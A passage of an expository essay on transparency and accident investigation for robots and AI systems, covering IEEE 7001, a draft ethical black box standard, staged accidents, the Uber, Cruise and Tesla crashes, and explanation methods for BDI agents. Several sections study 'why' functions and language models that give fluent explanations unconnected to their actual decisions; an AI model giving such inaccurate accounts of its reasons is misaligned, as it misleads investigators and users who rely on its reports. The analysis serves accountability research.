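People also move between groups. A nurse is a user when she sends the robot to the pharmacy and a bystander when someone else's delivery passes her in the corridor. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which people shifted between the viewpoints of different roles, so they left stakeholder groups out of their own scoresheet. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of generative AI, argues that no single standard can serve every user and context. Disclosure of AI involvement or content, which resembles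 level 1 for the public, was a priority for a third of the policymakers but only 13–15% of end users and builders. IEEE 7001's separate scales for each group at least let a buyer ask for more than disclosure.

### A toy bear and a hospital cleaner

IEEE 7001 has two procedures. A *System Transparency Assessment* records which levels an existing system meets, and a *System Transparency Specification* sets the levels that a new system must meet. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each with an invented robot.

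The transparency assessment examines RoboTED, a teddy bear that connects to the internet. It has a chatbot for conversation, cameras for eyes, and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cared for them, and that the child or the parents might trust it too much. It also found that the bear kept no log, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added a log.

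The specification is for a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals, clinics and care homes. Its maker, nextVac, already sells cleaners for homes. nextVac visits healthcare facilities to find out what staff and contractors need, then sets transparency levels before designing the product.

| Group | RoboTED: level reached | nextVac: level required |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents that explains the risks, and an interactive online guide | 1 and 2: a manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive guide for operators and managers |
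| Public and bystanders | 1: the bear announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes | 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what the cleaner is doing, physical cues show where its sensors are, and public information explains what data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 2: certification against a European standard for electric toys, and descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: safety certification, the same kinds of description, and a simulation of the robot |
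| Accident investigators | 2: a data log | 3: a log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: an ethical risk assessment that they can consult | 4: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and complete audit trails for all three |

RoboTED's assessment records only the transparency the robot already has. The nextVac specification must also justify any levels it leaves out, which Winfield and colleagues consider a benefit of the procedure. The company waives levels 3 and 4 for users because the cleaner has only a few behaviours, which it signals with lights and sounds, and needs no complex interface. It waives levels 4 and 5 for investigators because the cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn.

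The delivery robot might also have few behaviours, but under the same waiver an investigator could not always tell from its log why it acted. If the log showed a trolley approaching, no obstacle detected on the left and a decision to pass on the left, the program might have checked that the left side was clear, or it might always turn left. The investigator could find out which by reading the program's rules, but a neural network has no such rules to read, so the waiver is much safer for explicitly programmed robots.

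Even level 3 would have been difficult for nextVac to meet in 2021, because it requires a log that follows an existing standard, and there was no such standard for robots in general. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a first draft of one for robots that interact with people. In that draft, the field for a decision and its reason is optional.

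### What "compliant" means

According to Winfield and colleagues, a system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for at least one of the five groups. A delivery robot with a suitable user manual but no data recorder would comply, even though nobody could investigate its accidents properly. Compliance can therefore fall far short of the principle that people should always be able to understand why a system behaved as it did.

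The condition for compliance is weak. A robot may meet any combination of the five user levels, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. If the scales for the other four groups are all cumulative, each has six possible results, from 0 to 5, so there are 32 × 6⁴ = 41,472 possible profiles. All of them comply except the one with zeros for every group.

Winfield and colleagues accept that just calling a system "compliant" would be misleading. They want assessors to report the levels for each group, with the evidence, as in the RoboTED assessment. They leave open which levels are high enough, since this depends on the harm a system might do. A manual may be enough for a harmless gadget. For anything riskier, they recommend an ethical risk assessment using BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots.

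How much transparency a buyer gets therefore depends on the wording of the contract. A hospital that asks for a robot "compliant with IEEE 7001" may get only a manual. If it asks for level 4 transparency for accident investigators, it should get a log that includes the reasons for the robot's decisions.

### Difficulties that the drafters concede

The wording of each level had to suit every autonomous system, from a vacuum cleaner to a program that recommends loans, and still be precise enough for a yes-or-no answer. Winfield and colleagues admit this was difficult. The drafters could not always foresee what people would want the information for, so it was hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. They also had trouble judging what would be practical during the standard's lifetime, particularly for neural networks.

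They discussed whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an explanation that puts the events in context. If the system generates the explanation, it is interpreting events, which may introduce errors or bias. The best medium is not obvious either. A diagram may be clearer than text, and an alarm is better when everyone nearby needs to know something at once.

Transparency can also conflict with security, because secrecy is often a first line of defence. It can conflict with privacy too. RoboTED's eyes are cameras, and level 2 for investigators requires a log of sensor inputs, so making the toy more transparent could mean keeping more recordings of a child. The drafters also worry that explanations may make people too confident in a system.

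Some of the higher levels required techniques that were not ready for general use in 2021, including ways to answer "why" and "what if" questions and to better verify systems that learn. Winfield and colleagues argue that assessing learning systems is still worthwhile because it exposes the gaps. This argument is reasonable for a missing feature, since the assessor can record its absence, but it works less well for a feature that gives false information.

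### A "why" function can exist and give false answers

Checking that a feature is present makes sense for most of the requirements. A manual either exists or does not, and an assessor can run a robot and compare its log with what it did. Security auditors do a similar check when they verify that a hospital system encrypts patients' records. But this kind of check is not enough for a "why" function, which may produce fluent answers that have nothing to do with the robot's decisions.

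IEEE 7001 does not count such answers as transparency, because its definition requires information to be honest. Winfield and colleagues explain that false or deceptive information cannot comply. An assessor who knew that a robot's explanations were false would therefore have to refuse it level 3 for users, but the test for that level gives the assessor no way to find out whether they are false.

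Suppose the delivery robot has a "why" button. The assessor watches the robot pass a trolley, presses the button and hears that it turned left because the left side was clear. The robot gets level 3 because it has a function that explains its previous action. But if the program turns left whatever is there, the explanation is false, and the robot will give the same false explanation after an accident.

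Winikoff and colleagues say the published standard still has this gap. One of the standard's examples is a medical diagnosis system, which must let clinicians ask "why" and "what if" questions. They point out that the example does not cover how the system derives its explanations, or how anyone can know that an explanation matches the actual reason for a diagnosis.

This mattered less in 2021, when few robots could answer such questions. Large language models have since made answers easy to produce. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a three-day itinerary for Wellington, New Zealand, then asked why it had recommended a nearby wine region. It gave five reasons, including the short drive and the scenery. When they asked why it had not recommended a gelato café, it listed the café's attractions and suggested adding it to the trip, which did not answer the question. They had expected ChatGPT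 to do poorly and were surprised by the range of explanations it could offer, but they knew of no steps taken to make those explanations match the actual reasons.

RoboTED also has a chatbot, but it reaches only level 2 for users in its assessment. Its maker could use a current language model to add answers to "why" questions and claim level 3. Those answers still might not help a parent learn why the bear had crawled towards the stairs.

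Testing only whether a feature is present can even favour the less reliable system. Winikoff and colleagues also assessed a service robot that performs tasks such as serving coffee. Its planning program logs what the robot did and why. They rate explanations drawn from this log as reliable, but developers must assemble them by hand. Without an automatic "why" function, the robot would not reach level 3 on the scale for users, while a chatbot with unreliable explanations could. The robot would be rated more fairly on the scale for investigators, where level 4 gives credit for logging reasons.

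It is harder to test whether an explanation is true than whether the system provides one, but it is possible. Winikoff and colleagues propose a scoresheet with entries for how reliable a system's explanations are (low or high) and what its developers do to ensure this. Developers can generate explanations directly from the part of the program that makes the decisions, or from a log of the factors it considered. If they use a separate program, they need to test whether its explanations match how the system actually makes decisions.

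One test is to change the reason the robot gives and see whether its behaviour changes. Replaying the swerve with the left side blocked is one such test, and it can expose a reason that made no difference. Another test looks for causes the explanation leaves out, by searching for two situations in which the robot behaves differently even though everything its explanation mentions is the same. For example, suppose the robot explains the swerve by saying only that a trolley was approaching. If it brakes instead for the same trolley when carrying a heavier load, the load also affects its choice, and the explanation was incomplete.

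These tests cover only the situations somebody tries, so they cannot prove that every explanation will be true. But even a few replays would have caught the false explanation from the "why" button. A "high" rating on the scoresheet may be based on what the developers say about their own system. When Winikoff and colleagues published the scoresheet, only they had used it.

### Should a general standard test for truth?

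The drafters can reply that methods of this kind belong in more specialised standards. IEEE calls 7001 an "umbrella" standard, from which standards for particular fields, such as vehicles or healthcare, might develop. It sets out what a transparent system must provide and leaves the design to the maker. A good test for a delivery robot might involve staging encounters in a corridor, but that test would be useless for a program that analyses medical scans. Winfield and colleagues imagined a family of standards, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, that would adopt 7001's general definitions and make them more precise.

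This is a fair reason for leaving test methods out of IEEE 7001, but it doesn't explain why the standard couldn't require makers to have their own. The scoresheet question about how developers ensure that explanations are reliable is as general as anything in IEEE 7001, and Winikoff and colleagues applied it to a chatbot, a medical imaging program and several robotic systems. Level 3 for users could have required a "why" function together with documented evidence that its answers are true. An assessor could check for that evidence in the same yes-or-no way, and a specialised standard could define what counts as good evidence in its field.

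The defence also depends on specialised standards being written, and so far none seems to have appeared. IEEE lists 7001 as active, with no revision and no other project or standard from the same working group. IEEE withdraws active status from standards that go ten years without revision, so 7001 has until about the end of 2031. Another group could still write a 7001.1. IEEE 7014, a related 2024 standard on machines that imitate empathy, already has a specialised companion. IEEE's *PARs Under Development* lists both 7014 and 7014.1, a 2026 document on the same issue in general-purpose AI that acts as a partner.

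Certification has not filled the gap either. The criteria for IEEE's CertifAIEd programme cover transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. IEEE describes 7001 as complementing the wider effort behind this programme, but that is not the same as certifying that a robot meets particular 7001 levels. A separate IEEE group is drafting P8000.1, a method for scoring how trustworthy an AI system is, and IEEE reports that the group approved a first version in April 2026. The method is meant to account for how principles such as safety and robustness affect one another, whereas 7001 keeps the levels for each stakeholder group independent.

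### Use on real robots

Winfield and colleagues counted the use of IEEE 7001 on real systems as one sign of success, but nobody seems to have published a full assessment of a real robot against the standard by late 2026. *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues including Winfield, is the nearest equivalent to the nextVac case, but it used the risk assessment method in BS 8611 instead.

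Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) built transparency features based on IEEE 7001 into a humanlike robot that acted as the sales assistant in a mock hardware store. In *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, they analysed 146 people's visits to the store. The 21 people who met the transparent version saw explanatory signs, and the robot volunteered more information, disclosed where it came from and announced movements such as opening its hand. All 21 opened a customer account, for which the robot asked their name and email address, compared with 77% of the 22 people who met a neutral version. The groups were small, and the transparent robot also asked for the person's name more sympathetically, so the information alone may not explain the difference.

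In every version of the experiment, a hidden operator chose the robot's words from a set of prepared lines. Robot researchers often use this method to keep encounters comparable, and Heinisch and colleagues were studying people's emotions, not testing compliance. A robot whose every reply comes from an operator would hardly count as autonomous under IEEE 7001's definition. But the experiment shows that a robot can have signs, explanations and spoken warnings while the person choosing its words stays hidden.

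## What must a robot record so that an accident can be explained?

To explain an accident, an investigator needs a record, made at the time, of what the robot sensed, decided and did. Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders for this purpose since 1958, and a modern recorder stores more than 1,000 measurements, including the autopilot's settings. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots carry an equivalent device, which would continuously record sensor data and the relevant parts of the robot's internal state. Winfield and Jirotka argue that it would be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore who is responsible. They call the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be unethical to leave it out. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield says that the law should require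 one in all robots and some other AI systems.

A robot's recorder has to capture why the robot moved as well as how it moved, whereas investigators of an aircraft crash can ask a surviving pilot why the aircraft turned.

### What the draft standard requires

The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues published in 2022 covers social robots, which are designed to interact with people. It requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that a fault in the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. One claimed benefit of the recorder is that it could help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?", but a robot that read its own recorder would break this rule, according to a footnote in the draft. A separate device, such as a nurse's tablet, could read the log and give the answer instead.

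The recorder stores three types of record, each with a date and time:

- One *meta data* record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the recorder, and gives the name and contact details of a responsible person. The serial number and the operator's name are optional.
- One *data data* record gives the number of operational records in the memory and the times of the oldest and newest. An investigator can use it to check whether the memory still covers the accident.
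- Many *robot data* records contain the operational data, such as motor commands, actual motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound, spoken commands and decisions.

The first record would help the patient most, because it gives her somebody to call. But if the hospital owns a dozen identical robots, an investigator also needs the serial number to be sure the log is the right one.

Almost everything in the robot data records is optional. A recorder could satisfy this part of the draft by storing only times, the size of each record and a code for detecting errors. Some freedom is unavoidable, since a robot without a camera cannot store pictures, but the draft could have required each robot to record data from whatever sensors it has.

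The decision field holds a four-digit code, allowing up to 9,999 decisions, followed by an optional reason in words. The manufacturer or operator defines the codes. The draft's sample record comes from a small wheeled robot turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right, but the field contains only the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected". Without the list of codes, an investigator could not tell from this field that the robot had decided to turn left.

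### How long the memory lasts

When its memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest records, as flight recorders do. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, report that flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds.

Suppose the delivery robot writes ten 500-byte records a second and takes two 50-kilobyte pictures a second. The draft stores pictures as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for every byte, so each picture takes up 100 kilobytes. The recorder therefore stores

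10 × 500 + 2 × 100,000 = 205,000 bytes a second,

or 738 megabytes an hour. An 8-gigabyte memory would hold about 11 hours. The table compares this with other settings.

| What the robot records | Megabytes per hour | How long 8 gigabytes lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten records and two pictures a second | 738 | 11 hours |
| The same, without hexadecimal encoding | 378 | 21 hours |
| Ten records a second and no pictures | 18 | 18.5 days |
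| One record every 2 seconds and one picture every 10 seconds | 36.9 | 9 days |

The last row uses the draft's suggested default rates. At these rates the memory lasts much longer, but a robot travelling at one metre a second would cover two metres between records, so the whole swerve could go unrecorded. At ten records a second, an investigator would have about ten records of the second before the robot hit the patient.

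Eleven hours of memory is enough if somebody stops the robot and copies the log that evening. If the hospital sends the robot straight back to work, the recorder will overwrite its record of the accident within 11 hours of operation. The draft does not require the recorder to protect its memory after a collision. At the same rates, 256 gigabytes would last about two weeks, which would give the hospital more time to copy the log.

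### Altered records and false reasons

Each record ends with a checksum, a short code that the recorder computes from the rest of the record. If a memory fault changes a digit, the checksum will almost certainly not match the record, and the investigator will know that the record is damaged. The draft calls for a "non-cryptographic" function, which is suitable for detecting accidental damage like this.

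A checksum does not protect against someone who alters the log on purpose. A technician who wanted to hide the left turn could change the motor commands, then compute and store a new checksum using the same function, and the altered record would pass the test. The manufacturer and the hospital would both have access to the robot after an accident, and either might have something to hide.

Cryptography could make alterations detectable. The recorder could sign each record with a secret key held in a protected chip, so that anyone could check the signature but nobody without the key could forge it. If each signed record also included a code computed from the previous record, investigators could detect the removal of a record from the middle of the log. Someone could still destroy the recorder, or leave the robot running until it overwrote the evidence, so an outside party would also need a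 copy soon after the accident.

Winfield (2022) describes *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* as incomplete, since it covers only which data to save and in what format. The draft also specifies a 64-bit checksum but provides a field of eight hexadecimal characters, which can hold only 32 bits.

Even a log that nobody has altered may contain false reasons if the software that supplies them is wrong. Winfield's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021) shows how an early version of the recorder might store a decision as the code for "turn left", an angle of 40 degrees and the reason "avoid obstacle right". Most of the recorder's software would work on any robot, but a programmer has to write the function that collects the data separately for each type of robot.

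A recorded reason should be reliable if the program that chooses the movement also writes out the rule it applied. To save work, a programmer might instead attach a fixed phrase to each decision code, so that a delivery robot logged "left side clear" every time it passed a trolley, whether or not it had checked. A signature on that record would prove only that nobody had changed the entry since the recorder stored it, not that the reason was true.

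An investigator can partly check the logged reason against the other fields in the record. In the draft's sample record, two of the eight infrared readings are higher than the rest, which fits the logged reason that the robot had detected an obstacle. But the same readings would also fit a program that turns left at every obstacle, so the investigator would still have to read the program or replay the scene.

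### Pictures of everyone else in the corridor

At two pictures a second, the delivery robot's memory would hold about 78,000 photographs of hospital corridors, many showing patients. A care robot would record even more private material. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) expected the log of a robot in an elderly person's flat to include video, voice recordings and sensor data on the person's location.

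Winfield, Winkle and colleagues would ideally record both the sound from a robot's microphones and the text its speech recogniser produced. If an old woman called for help and the robot did nothing, investigators could compare the two to find out whether it misheard her or recognised her words but failed to act, which they couldn't tell from the text alone.

The proposals for protecting privacy are much less detailed than those for recording. Overwriting all but the latest hours of data helps, as does taking fewer pictures. A paper on wearable robots, discussed below, mentions informed consent and strong data protection without working out the details. Consent might suit someone who chooses to live with a care robot, but it is less practical for the patient with the walking frame, who only happened to be in the corridor.

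The robot could also store the positions of the people it detects and discard the pictures. This would save most of the memory, but in the most important case here, where the robot never detected the patient, only a picture could show that she was there. A better compromise might be to encrypt the pictures and have someone other than the hospital or the manufacturer hold the key and release it only after an accident.

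Winfield, Winkle and colleagues explain that information collected in a major air accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. This rule is meant to encourage people to speak openly. Applied to robots, it would protect bystanders from some misuse of their pictures, but it could keep the evidence from a patient who wanted to sue.

### Staged accidents

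The recorder needs to work in an actual investigation, where people are upset and remember things differently. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues first worked through an invented case. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot does not raise the alarm. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the smart-home system and was getting faulty sensor readings, but it contains no record of the fall. The likely explanation for the faulty readings comes from the cleaner, who had been wiping the robot with disinfectant every week.

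To combine such evidence, the investigators use *why-because analysis*. They draw a diagram of the events and ask whether the outcome would still have happened without each suspected cause. For example, Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have raised the alarm because it also depended on the failed connection. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed in one of its main safety functions, largely because too many of its safeguards relied on a single connection.

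The RoboTIPS project, run by researchers in Bristol and Oxford, then staged accidents with volunteers. Most of the actors knew only their own roles, so they witnessed events for the first time. The investigators, also volunteers, arrived afterwards to interview the witnesses and examine the log. The organisers knew what had happened, so they could tell whether the investigators were right, which is rarely possible with a real accident.

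The project first staged a version of Rose's accident in a pilot in April 2022. A colleague played the victim, renamed Ross, while a humanoid robot called Pepper wandered around the flat. Two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident from the log and from testimony that Winfield describes as "not always reliable". According to RoboTIPS (2025), the investigators at the full event that July also reached the right answer. In June 2023 the project used a scenario in which a girl had become unhealthily attached to a robotic toy dog and a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, to avoid acting out harm to a child, and the investigators identified the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

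The third scenario is the most informative, partly because something went wrong that the organisers had not planned. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, describe a warehouse worker, Paul, who wears an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps his arms lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and carries on alone, until a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from raising his hands. His manager suspects that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

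The recorder stored 12 values once a second. Six covered the electrical activity of Paul's arm muscles and the resulting decisions to move the elbows, and the other six gave the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, a minor fault stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle readings.

The log supported Paul's account of his own accident. All the values dropped to zero when he fell, which the investigators took as proof that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had in fact disconnected it. The investigators were much less certain about the scuffle because they did not have the muscle readings. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike, but they never established whether Mike was pushed or tripped.

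Winfield, Webb and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss. But in the discussion afterwards, participants realised that a broken recorder could also produce zeros. They recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry that confirms the robot is powered and working. The investigators also found the muscle and control data hard to understand and asked for a tool to plot or replay them. IEEE 7001 requires such a tool only at its highest level for accident investigators.

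The investigators also questioned their decision to hold the interviews before reading the log. They thought reading the log first would have helped them ask better questions, but it might also have biased them, because a log is persuasive even though it is incomplete. The exoskeleton's log did not record the manager's advice to stop work or the supervisor's absence, both of which contributed to the accident.

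These exercises show that investigators can use such a recorder to reach the right answer. They are weaker evidence of how much it helps, since no second team in the exoskeleton study tried to explain the accident from testimony alone. They also provide little evidence about whether a recorder can help explain complicated decisions. The exoskeleton had lost power, and the Pepper robot in the full care-home exercise followed a predefined behaviour, so investigators in both cases did not have to work out why a learned program had chosen one movement over another.

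### Uber in Tempe: a detailed log

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, obtained about 39 minutes of driving data from Uber and used it to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman.

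| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
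| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time its classification of her changed, it stopped using its record of where she had been. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily across the road.

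The software did not detect the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

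An investigator would want something close to this from the delivery robot. The log recorded the changing classifications, and knowledge of the design explained why they mattered. A recorder sampling every two seconds would have produced only two or three records between the first detection and the impact, and missed most of the changes.

Volvo also needed the logged data to simulate what would have happened with its own emergency braking switched on. Uber had arranged for that system to switch off when the test software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, based on the video. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

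Some of the most damaging evidence came from a camera pointed at the operator. It showed that she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A recorder designed to protect the operator's privacy might not have kept this footage.

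The investigators depended heavily on Uber's cooperation. Uber supplied the data and, at their request, a playback of the events, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division as a member of the group that examined the automation. The investigators could check Uber's figures for the car's movements against Volvo's control modules, which had recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, and the two agreed. But the modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the woman, so the evidence in the table comes from Uber alone.

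Recording, interpretation and disclosure all worked in this case. The failures were in the software's design and Uber's supervision of its operators.

### Cruise in San Francisco: an incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It had not detected that she was under it, and it then dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over to the side of the road. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, gives the official account in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

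The car had recorded video of the dragging. The next morning, Cruise employees described the accident to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show the video, but technical difficulties stopped that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise submitted a written report that was supposed to cover events before, during and after the crash, but it also left out the dragging. Cruise gave the regulator a copy of the video the same day, but omitted the dragging again in a report ten days after the accident. It did mention the dragging in its 30-day report (Smith, 2024).

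According to Cruise's summary of an investigation by its law firm, employees intended to play the full video to officials and let the "video speak for itself", but internet problems probably interfered in three meetings. Smith notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that lets prosecutors revive the case if the company breaks the terms.

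Cruise's car recorded the crash, but the company's report of it was false. Handing over the video did not make up for this, because a regulator uses the written account to decide what is important and what to look for. California's motor vehicle department also complained that it had learned of the dragging only from another agency, according to Luu's notes on the law firm's report. The department suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers three weeks after the crash.

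The accident also shows why investigators need other evidence besides a log of reasons. Fortune (2024) reports that the car wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision, which led it to pull over. If its log had included a field for reasons, the entry might have read "side impact: pulling over". That entry would have correctly recorded why the software moved the car, but an investigator would have needed the video to discover that the classification was wrong.

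### Tesla in Key Largo: data that the company did not produce

The 2019 Tesla crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon raised a different problem. George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing next to the SUV.

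The car recorded the crash and sent Tesla a snapshot of it. As with Cruise, the failure was in disclosure, because Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data, though the judge did not find that this was intentional. Interpreting the data was less of a problem, since both sides relied on the snapshot once they had it.

A hospital should not have to hire a hacker, as the plaintiffs did, to find out what its own robot recorded. This is a practical reason to use an open format like the one in the draft standard, which anyone may read and implement for free. The hospital would also need its own copy of the log, because an open format would be little use if the robot sent the log to the manufacturer and deleted the original.

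The jury ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, a total of $242.6 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending, with its latest update in July.

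The Chamber, a business lobby that supports Tesla, objects to the size of the punitive damages and to what it sees as a new duty on carmakers to install non-standard features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the three state attorneys general who support Tesla's appeal want the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages if it does not overturn the verdict. A ruling on those points could change what Tesla has to pay without settling what a manufacturer must do to find and hand over its crash data.

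## Can explanations be proved correct when a robot's decisions are explicitly programmed?

Explanations of why the robot made a decision can mostly be proved correct. If a programmer wrote the rules that a robot follows, other software can take the reason for a movement from the rule that produced it, and a proof can cover every decision the rules allow. But the rules depend on information from the sensors, so an explanation can be correct even when the decision was based on wrong information.

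Much of the research concerns BDI agents, which are programs that choose actions based on stored beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a statement that the program currently treats as true, such as "the left side is clear". A desire is a goal, such as delivering medicines to a ward. An intention is a goal that the program is pursuing, usually with a plan for achieving it. The terms come from a philosophical account of how people act, but here they refer to data that an engineer can look up.

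### From a sensor reading to a swerve

Suppose the delivery robot runs on a BDI agent, and the programmer has written two plans for a blocked corridor:

- If the way ahead becomes blocked and the agent believes that the left is clear, swerve left.
- If the way ahead becomes blocked and the agent does not believe that the left is clear, stop.

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, describe how GWENDOLEN, a programming language for BDI agents, runs plans like these. In simplified form, the agent repeats this cycle:

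1. It takes in information from the sensors, adds new beliefs and removes those that no longer hold. When the linen trolley rolls out, it adds "the way ahead is blocked".
2. It picks something to deal with from a queue, in this case the new belief.
3. It finds the plans for that event whose conditions match its beliefs. If it believes that the left is clear, only the swerve qualifies.
4. It selects a plan. If several qualify, it normally takes the one that comes first in the program.
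5. It carries out the next step of the plan, here the command to swerve left, and starts again.

### How the "why" button finds its answer

Koeman and colleagues built a prototype that answers "why" questions from a trace, which is a stored list of the events in this cycle. The trace records changes in the agent's beliefs, goals and plans, because saving its entire state at every step would slow it down. The software then works backwards using fixed rules:

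- The agent acted because it had selected a plan that contained the action.
- It selected the plan because the plan's condition held and some event called for a response.
- It held a belief because the sensors supplied it, an earlier plan added it or it was there from the start.

The delivery robot would answer that it selected the swerving plan because the way ahead was blocked and it believed the left was clear. The explanation normally stops there, but the user can click on a belief to ask where it came from. For "the left is clear", the answer is "percept", meaning that the belief came from the sensors, and the trace goes back no further.

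This explanation is faithful if the trace is accurate, because the plan it names is the one that sent the command to the wheels. Mistakes can still enter when the software translates the program's terms into English with a dictionary that a programmer writes for each application. If the dictionary translated `clear(left)` as "nobody was on the left", the explanation would go beyond what the program had checked.

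Koeman and colleagues tried the button on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route based on the wind and the acceptable risk. The program's developers thought the explanations would be useful to expert operators, but no one formally evaluated them.

### Beliefs, desires and valuings

People explain their own actions in similar terms. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a boy who opens a window because he believes someone is outside, or because he wants to see who it is. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues) argues for explaining robots' behaviour with the same concepts, including "valuings", which are preferences between options. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko) reports a survey in which people were particularly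 likely to prefer explanations that included valuings. The survey also provided evidence that explanations with only one reason were too short.

Complete explanations can be too long, however. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can go to the kitchen, which requires a staff card, to the office of a colleague called Ann, if she is in, or to a shop. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

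- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Someone who asks "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" presumably accepts that the agent was going to the kitchen. Winikoff's method therefore leaves out the reasons for going there and keeps only that the agent had its own card and preferred it to a colleague's. If the question doesn't name an alternative, the method finds all possible alternatives and keeps any reason that is relevant to at least one of them. It needs to handle both cases because only 28% of the why-questions in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a dataset of questions that people would put to robots, named an alternative. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari use the trace and the conditions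 attached to each plan to answer the same kind of question for agents written in AgentSpeak, another BDI language.

An explanation that cites a valuing may be less faithful than one that cites a belief. In its basic form, Winikoff's method infers that the agent preferred the option it took to any others available. But a GWENDOLEN agent with two suitable plans normally takes the first one in the program. Suppose the delivery robot could either swerve or stop, and the programmer happened to list swerving first. "I preferred swerving to stopping" would sound like a considered judgement, but the robot swerved because that plan was listed first. Winikoff mentions that programmers can attach explicit values to the options, which makes the explanations more precise. The explanations are faithful only if the agent also uses those values when it chooses.

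### Testing the shorter answers

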